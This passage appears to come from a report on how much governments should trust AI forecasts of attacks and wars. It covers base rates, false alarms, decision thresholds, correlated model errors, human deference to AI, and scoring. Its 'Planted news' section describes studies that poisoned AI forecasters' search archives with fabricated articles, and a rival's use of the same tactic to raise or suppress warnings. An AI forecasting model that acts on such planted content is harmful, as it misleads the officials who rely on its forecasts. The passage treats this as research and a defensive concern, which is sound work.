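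Its other examples are no stronger. The system reportedly gave a high probability that Russia would escalate if the West imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine, but the West never imposed one, so nobody can check the forecast. It also reportedly predicted, days in advance, a ship seizure off Cuba that the company calls a "black swan". BriefGlance thinks this was one of a series of American interceptions of oil tankers in late 2025 and early 2026. If so, the base rate was already high, and predicting another one took little skill.

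False alarms are a particular concern for these simulations. BriefGlance mentions a 2024 study in which language models playing diplomats tended to escalate, and the models that Li and colleagues tested made their worst errors by predicting escalation that didn't happen. A system with that bias will look accurate whenever a war breaks out, and a company has little reason to advertise its forecasts for crises that ended without one.

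### A public record on American politics

Some AI forecasting companies publish dated forecasts before the outcome is known. In the summer of 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, collected forecasts of US political events from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes the AI systems' reasoning and keeps questions on display after they resolve or Metaculus cancels them, so a company can't quietly remove forecasts that turned out wrong.

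American politics is easier to predict than a rival's war plans in one respect, because reporters have far better access to the people who make the decisions. But the comparison still tests how well AI predicts political events relative to people who study them for a living.

The forecasts are hard to rank fairly because they were made on different dates. Mantic's are from June 16, the other two companies' are from July, the experts had until July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each month until the end of the year. The right forecast is about 50% on June 16 and, if it still hasn't happened, 39% on August 11. If it never happens, the earlier forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the later one 0.15, although both gave the right probability when they made their forecasts.

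Bright Line Watch also asked the experts about only six of the events, which is too few to settle who forecasts better. If each event had a 20% chance of happening, a forecaster who gave each one 35% would still outscore a forecaster who correctly gave each one 20% about a third of the time.

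## How much weight an AI warning should carry

How much a government should trust an AI warning depends partly on how good the system is and how rare the event is. When an event is rare, even a good system like VIEWS can raise mostly false alarms.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system raises an alarm before 82% of attacks and in 4% of cases where no attack follows. The proliferation experts in Tetlock's 25-year study reached those rates at one cutoff. They are only an illustration here, because nobody has shown that AI can match them for attacks. The table applies these rates to 10,000 cases.

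| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 820 | 360 | 69% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 82 | 396 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 8 | 400 | 2% | 0.02% |

The alarm is equally informative in every row, because it always multiplies the odds of an attack by 82/4, or 20.5. But if the odds start at 1 to 999, an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 49. For alarms to be right half the time at a base rate of 0.1%, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 4% to about 0.08%, roughly a fiftyfold reduction.

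A base rate of 10% might suit a crisis in which a rival has massed its army on a border. For two hostile states in an ordinary month, the rate is probably closer to 0.1%, and may be even lower. A system that checked 50 such pairs every week would raise about 100 false alarms a year.

The easiest response to an alarm is to check again. If a second system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance of attack rises from 17% to 81% at a base rate of 1%, and from 2% to 30% at a base rate of 0.1%. The chance rises this much only if the two systems make unrelated errors.

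### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Let C be the cost of preparing for an attack, which a government pays whether or not the attack comes. Let L be the loss that preparing would avoid if it does come. If the probability of attack is p, preparing saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L

If preparing costs $5 million and avoids a loss of $100 million, the threshold for preparing is a 5% chance of attack. In the 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, a government that never prepares loses $10 billion, and one that always prepares spends $50 billion. A government that prepares only when the system raises an alarm spends $2.4 billion on 478 alarms and loses $1.8 billion in the 18 attacks the system misses, for a total of $4.2 billion. That is less than half of what it would lose by never preparing, even though five out of six alarms are false.

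When the possible loss is enormous, a warning should be taken seriously even if the probability is tiny. Grabo gives the example of evidence, "however tenuous", that terrorists had a nuclear weapon and were preparing to set it off in an American city.

Some preparations can make matters worse, though. Large-scale mobilization is expensive and frightens the public, and Grabo warns that it may provoke a rival who has not yet decided to attack into striking first. That risk belongs on the cost side. Suppose a deployment costs 2 units and would save 100 if the rival was going to attack. If the rival wasn't, the deployment has a 5% chance of provoking a war that costs 500. It is then worthwhile only when

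100p > 2 + 25(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 22%. Without the risk of provocation, the threshold would be 2%.

A government can therefore match its response to the probability. The thresholds in this table are rough judgments, and would change with the stakes.

| Response | Drawbacks | Act above about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second analysis, redirect a satellite | Takes time from other work | 1% |
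| Move ships out of harbor, stock medical supplies, brief allies in private | Modest cost, easy to reverse | 5% |
| Warn the public, send weapons to a threatened ally | Economic damage, some risk of provocation | 25% |
| Call up reserves, move large forces to the border | Very expensive, may trigger the attack | 50% |
| Strike first | Irreversible | No AI forecast is enough |

An AI system should give officials a probability instead of a simple alarm, because false alarms and missed warnings harm an admiral and a finance minister differently, so they need different thresholds for acting. Sometimes one forecaster is better at every threshold. Tetlock and colleagues found that the proliferation experts had this advantage over generalists, so a government should have preferred the experts' forecasts however it weighed the two kinds of error.

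### False alarms and averted attacks

Officials who hear many false alarms tend to stop listening. When Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940, after many postponements, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces. Grabo adds that in Korea in late 1950, a delay in China's main offensive helped persuade the advancing American and UN troops that it would never come.

How much a false alarm should reduce trust depends on the probability that came with it. If the system gives a 17% chance of attack with each alarm, there is a 39% chance that five alarms in a row will be false, so such a run is no reason to switch it off. If it had given a 70% chance each time, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be only 0.2%, and something would almost certainly be wrong with the system. Officials can't distinguish these cases if they hear only that there is an alarm.

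When a warning prevents an attack, it is recorded as a false alarm, which can also make later forecasts worse. Suppose an agency forecasts a 40% chance of attack on 100 occasions, and 40 attacks would happen if the government did nothing. The government responds every time and deters half of them. Only 20 attacks happen, so the forecasts look twice as high as they should have been. If the agency lowers its forecasts to 20% to correct for this, and the government responds only to forecasts above 25%, the government will stop responding and all 40 attacks will happen.

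Agencies can limit this problem with a pair of conditional forecasts, one assuming that the government does nothing and the other that it takes a particular step. Over many warnings the government will sometimes do nothing, and those occasions provide a check on the first kind of forecast. (It is an imperfect check, since governments are more likely to ignore the warnings they find least convincing.)

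### When several systems agree

Officials naturally take a warning more seriously when several agencies' systems agree, but those systems may run on the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For copies of one model, the measured ρ was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing models from different developers lowered ρ to 0.40, which raised the equivalent number to 2.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ. The models tested were small and answered questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not hold for large models that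 forecast wars.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models shared mistakes. If two perfect forecasters both give an event its true chance of 30% and it happens, they have the same error.

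The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On warning questions "yes" usually means an attack, so a bias like this could produce false alarms in several agencies at once. These models are now old and had no access to news, and newer models may not share the bias. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, although the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

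When two agencies both report an alarm, it matters a great deal whether their systems make the same errors. At a base rate of 1%, the chance of attack is 81% if the errors are unrelated, but still only 17% if both agencies run the same model on the same news. Someone should find out which models and sources each agency used before an official treats their agreement as confirmation.

### Planted news

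A rival can also try to mislead the system. Lu (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added fabricated articles to the news archive that three small AI forecasters searched. Their Brier score on 500 questions rose from 0.18 to 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Large deployed forecasting systems are vulnerable too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that their searches picked up a fabricated article in about 90% of runs. When asked whether passages were fake, a model flagged the fabrication but also nearly half of the genuine news. The strongest combination of defenses helped but discarded two-fifths of the genuine news the system had found.

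It is less clear how often propaganda already affects AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. A later academic audit of four chatbots found disinformation in only 5% of answers, but it used just 13 prompts (UTS, 2025). We can't infer much from either result about a rival who targets one agency's forecasts before an attack.

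Such a rival could try to push the forecast down before an attack. It could also push the forecast up repeatedly when no attack is coming, until officials stop listening. An agency can partly protect itself by running each forecast both with and without articles from the open web. If one article moves the probability from 10% to 40%, an analyst should check that article before the forecast reaches a minister.

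### How far people defer to machines

People can trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

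Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of all trials, so bad advice misled each group at roughly twice these rates. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. The public hardly reacted to that information.

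Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may greatly overstate how often people rejected good advice. The number of trials suggests that the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds in which a participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Identifying a plane in ten seconds is also very different from deciding whether to believe a forecast of war. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes a little closer, because its participants made numerical forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. They gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from a human expert. Someone who started at 10% and received advice of 50% would end up at 36% if it came from the AI and 32% if it came from the expert. The margins of error are wide enough that the AI may have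 had no advantage.

These experiments give little reason to think that officials will simply obey a machine. They suggest that officials' training should cover the system's track record, since the cadets responded to evidence of testing. A short introduction to AI might do harm if it gives only a little knowledge to officials who had none.

### What senior officials wanted to know

British intelligence bodies commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to present AI-derived intelligence to the people who act on it. Hughes, Carter and colleagues gathered views from 30 people, mostly in government, then ran an exercise in which they gave 16 senior officials made-up results from a plausible AI system during a simulated threat to an election.

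The officials questioned the AI's results much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted it more to spot that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. That fits the cost-loss rule well. But the officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

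Hughes and colleagues recommend that the main report always be readable without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request. Short, optional expert briefings would come just before major decisions, and a formal accreditation program would set minimum standards for the systems. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, and combine these into a single confidence rating.

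The single rating could mislead if officials apply it to rare events. A minister who hears that a system is "82% accurate" may well think that an alarm has an 82% chance of being right, when the true figure could be 17% or 2%. It would be safer to write: "We expect about 17 of every 100 alarms like this one to be followed by an attack." Words such as "probable" are a poor substitute because, as Grabo notes, they convey quite different likelihoods even to analysts who have discussed the same evidence at length.

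The report should also show how far forecasts differ. If three models give an attack a 5% chance and a fourth gives it 65%, the average is 20%, but a minister would want to know what evidence led to the higher forecast. Grabo thinks a consensus that hides such a split can be dangerous, because in nearly every past failure somebody was right but never got a proper hearing.

The British exercise took place in January 2024, when AI was much weaker at forecasting, and the officials knew researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became familiar. But familiarity is a poor reason to ask for less unless the system's track record has also improved.

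### Generative AI in a nuclear crisis

Even in a nuclear crisis, an attack is very unlikely on any given day, and a nuclear response cannot be reversed. Suppose the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on only 0.1% of days without one. If the system raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would still be only about 1%.

Generative AI adds a danger because it can produce a vivid account of what the rival will do next. Leaders who have seen the same simulated path to nuclear war many times may come to see it as normal. They may then interpret an ambiguous move as the next step on that path and raise their alert level. The rival may raise its alert level in response, which would make the simulation seem correct.

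Nobody has seen this happen in a real crisis, but some evidence supports parts of it. In the tests described in the previous section, language models tended to expect too much escalation. They may have learned this from what people write, since historians write more about crises that led to war than about those that didn't. Iran's retaliation for American strikes in 2025 shows how much context can matter. Iran fired at a US base in Qatar but avoided causing casualties. That was a sign of restraint, but a system counting missile launches would have recorded it as escalation. A current language model could probably recognize the restraint if it knew the background.

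Some scholars hope that AI will calm crises by helping leaders see the rival's point of view and find ways to back down. It could do this most safely during planning, when leaders have time to question its suggestions. Once a crisis has begun, an AI warning should lead to checks, such as calling the rival or consulting a different sensor, rather than to a higher nuclear alert.

### A graded rule of trust

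The weight a forecast deserves depends first on the type of question. The table gives a starting point for a good system in late 2026.

| Type of question | Weight for the AI forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an existing pattern will continue, such as next month's deaths in a current war | Use it as the default, if it has beaten a simple rule | VIEWS separates violent places from peaceful ones very well, but simple rules are hard to beat |
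| Public political events within about five months, such as elections | Equal to a good human team; average the two | The near-tie with professional forecasters on FutureEval |
| A rival's secret decision within a few months, from public sources | Enough for investigation and cheap precautions | The Metaculus crowd gave Russia's invasion 35% in December 2021, when the CIA's director already expected it |
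| The same kind of decision, with access to secret files | No extra weight until the agency has tested the system with and without the files | Ukraine suggests that the files could help greatly, but nobody has published such a test |
| A great power's choices more than a year ahead, or the use of nuclear weapons | Use it for scenarios, and plan from base rates | There are almost no comparable cases and no scored AI forecasts |

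The middle row matters most for strategic warning, but its evidence comes from human forecasters, since no good AI system was making public forecasts of the invasion at the time. A forecast given a cautious starting weight can still be a reason to act. At 35%, the cost-loss rule would already have justified sending weapons to Ukraine.

A warning may deserve even less weight if it covers a longer period than the system was tested on. If developers have tested a system only on questions that resolved within five months, a government should adjust the system's 18-month forecast part of the way back toward the base rate. With a base rate of 5% and a forecast of 30%, it might plan on 15 or 20%. There is no formula for the size of this adjustment until someone has scored forecasts made 18 months ahead.

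A tested record should override all of this. If events the system gave a 40% chance have happened 25% of the time, officials should treat its next 40% forecast as 25%. The agency should also check how the system updates its forecasts when news breaks. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, after new evidence. If a system has that fault, its probability will be too low just after a rival's troops start to move.

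This rule allows for AI to improve, though it may look too cautious to people who have watched AI forecasters catch up with the best humans in little more than a year. A system that scores well on several hundred questions about rivals' hidden decisions would earn more weight, whether or not anyone understands how it does so.

### How an agency could keep score

Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian intelligence reports shows that an agency can score its forecasts. To score AI warnings, an agency would have to write each one as an event, a deadline and a probability, and store it before the outcome is known. It would also need to record which model produced the warning, what information the model had and how the government responded.

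An agency should also score the months when it issued no warning, because otherwise it will never learn how often it missed an attack. It could do this by asking a fixed list of questions every month, such as whether each of 50 rivalries will produce an armed clash within 90 days. Someone outside the warning office should decide how each question turned out.

Attacks are so rare that it would take decades to judge a system on its forecasts of them alone. If a system correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 2% chance, there is still a 13% chance that none of them will happen. The agency could learn faster by also testing the system on more frequent events, such as a rival calling up reserves, extending an exercise or recalling its ambassador. Doing well on these wouldn't prove that the system can foresee a war, but doing badly would be a reason to give it little trust on harder questions.

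The share of alarms that prove right is a bad way to compare warning systems. Suppose there are 10 attacks in 1,000 cases, preparing costs 1 unit, and an attack on an unprepared government costs 50 units.

| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 5 | 5 | 50% | 260 |
| Sensitive system | 8 | 40 | 17% | 148 |

The cautious system looks more reliable, but the government would lose much more by using it. An agency should therefore report losses like these next to the Brier score and the AUC. The value assigned to each loss is partly a political judgment, so ministers should set it before a surprise occurs.

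AI systems also change faster than their track records grow. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from what the models had learned. Replacing a model doesn't solve the problem, because the new one has no record, and testing it on old questions risks leakage. An agency could run both models on the same open questions for a few months before switching. If the new model does better on the frequent questions, the agency can reasonably start using it, but should keep the old thresholds for expensive or provocative steps until the new model has its own record.
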